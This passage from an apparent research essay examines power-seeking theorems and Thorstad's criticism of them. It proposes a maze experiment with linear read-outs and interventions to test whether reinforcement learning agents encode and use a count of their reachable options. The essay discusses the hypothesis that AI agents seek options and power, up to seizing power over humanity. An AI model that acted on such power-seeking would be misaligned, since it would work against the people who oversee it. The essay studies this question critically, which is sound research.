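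The number n appears only in the researchers' proof. Each of these agents pursues its own goal, and none has to represent that there are nine states. So even if a trained agent reliably avoided dead ends, we couldn't conclude that it had a concept of optionality. The proof's assumptions are also strong. Krakovna and Kramar list them as simplifications for later work to relax, and picking a goal at random from those that fit is a poor description of how a network generalises if training favours some of those goals over others. The proof doesn't directly describe goal-conditioned agents, because they receive their goals as inputs.

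Thorstad mostly criticizes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. He notes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He also objects to drawing conclusions from what an agent would do if its rewards were rearranged. An agent that prefers shutdown acts on the rewards it has, and he calls the fact that most rearrangements would make it prefer something else "motivationally inert".

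That second point is weaker for agents trained on many goals. If only one state is rewarded, moving the reward to another state produces another goal from the training set, so the agent has actually trained on the rearranged versions. Once it knows its current goal, the other versions still don't affect what it should do. But when it has to move before learning the goal, it should maximise a sum that includes all of them.

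None of this affects whether a network encodes its options, which we can settle by examining its features, or the modest claim that keeping options open is often useful. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the criticism, cites a result by Dmitri Gallow that agents would tend to pursue a few things, including preserving options, even if we assume very little about their designers. Thorstad disputes the much larger conclusion that such agents would seize power over humanity, and finding a reachability count inside a maze-running agent would not support that conclusion.

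An agent can value options because they are useful or for their own sake. An agent that learns its goal late should prefer the hub because being there helps it later. If it also values options for their own sake, it will go out of its way for them even when they are useless. In the three-room example, an agent that already knows its goal is the first room does best to go straight there. If it still detours through the hub, it either values the hub beyond its use or is following a habit from training. Altering the encoded count would help distinguish these explanations.

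More options are not always better. A car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000 has given up the option of paying more, and may get a better price as a result. An agent alone in a maze never faces this problem because nobody responds to what it could do, so a preference learned there for having many reachable states could serve it badly in a negotiation.

### An experiment that could decide

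Researchers could test most of this with small networks by training two agents with the same architecture on the same random mazes. One would receive its goal at the start of each run. The other would receive a blank in place of its goal until it had passed the first fork. Both should learn from the same recorded runs, so that they are equally familiar with the junctions. A second pair would train in the same way but earn reward for staying at the goal instead of for reaching it.

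The mazes need places where the measures give different values. Ledges distinguish the total number of reachable states from closeness to the centre, and forced corridors distinguish coverage from choice. A small Dreamland of states that are never goals distinguishes the number of all reachable states from the number of relevant ones. A random device like the hat would distinguish the sum of goal values from empowerment.

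*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It uses linear read-outs, applied square by square, to find where the agent will step and which way it will push each box. It also uses a comparison to check how much of the read-outs' success comes from what the agent represents and how much from computation the read-outs have learned to do themselves. The maze experiment could use the same method to read out each square's discounted count, POWER and empowerment. The researchers would fit the read-outs in some mazes, test them in others, and compare them with equally simple read-outs from the picture of the maze and from an untrained network. The read-outs should also give the same number for a square when the agent's goal changes.

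Once the researchers can read the encoded number square by square, they can test whether the agent uses it. At a fork where both branches are equally good for the current goal, they can raise the number on the squares of one branch and see whether the agent turns that way. They would have to leave the features for walls and for the current goal's value unchanged, and repeat the test with random changes of the same size.

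A good read-out may well fail this test. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured how often changing a network's hidden state along a read-out changed its action accordingly. Most read-outs had little effect, but the one for the directions in which boxes would move had a strong effect, and the one for the agent's own direction had a mild one. That study searched for the intervention strength that worked best, so the maze experiment should choose the strength in one set of mazes and report results from another. About 400 forks in each condition would usually be enough to detect a shift from 50% to 60%. The experiment would also need several training runs, because two networks trained in the same way can store things differently.

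If the late-goal agents turned towards the raised number in new mazes and the early-goal agents didn't, the concept would come from having to move before the goal is known. If the early-goal agents did so too, ordinary goal-reaching would be enough. That would be surprising, because nothing in their training rewards it. More likely, the early-goal agents would encode the average goal value but ignore it. Researchers could then freeze these agents' features and train only a new output layer on late goals. If that layer learned the task much faster than one attached to an untrained network, and the advantage disappeared after they removed the encoded number, the early-goal agents would have had a usable count without using it.

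The agents rewarded for staying would show whether the variable can be called optionality. If it can, the number they encode should be higher at the hub than in the forced corridor, while the number encoded by agents rewarded for arriving should be higher in the corridor. If both kinds of agent encoded a higher number in the corridor, their networks would have learned only coverage.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. As Baker and colleagues note, a failed read-out rules out information only in the format it was designed to detect, and the same information may be there in another format. A linear read-out, for example, can't detect how far a state's vector is from the centre. The researchers would have to test for a few formats before concluding that the agents don't encode their options. But each more flexible read-out would make it harder to tell whether the agent or the read-out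 had computed the number of options.
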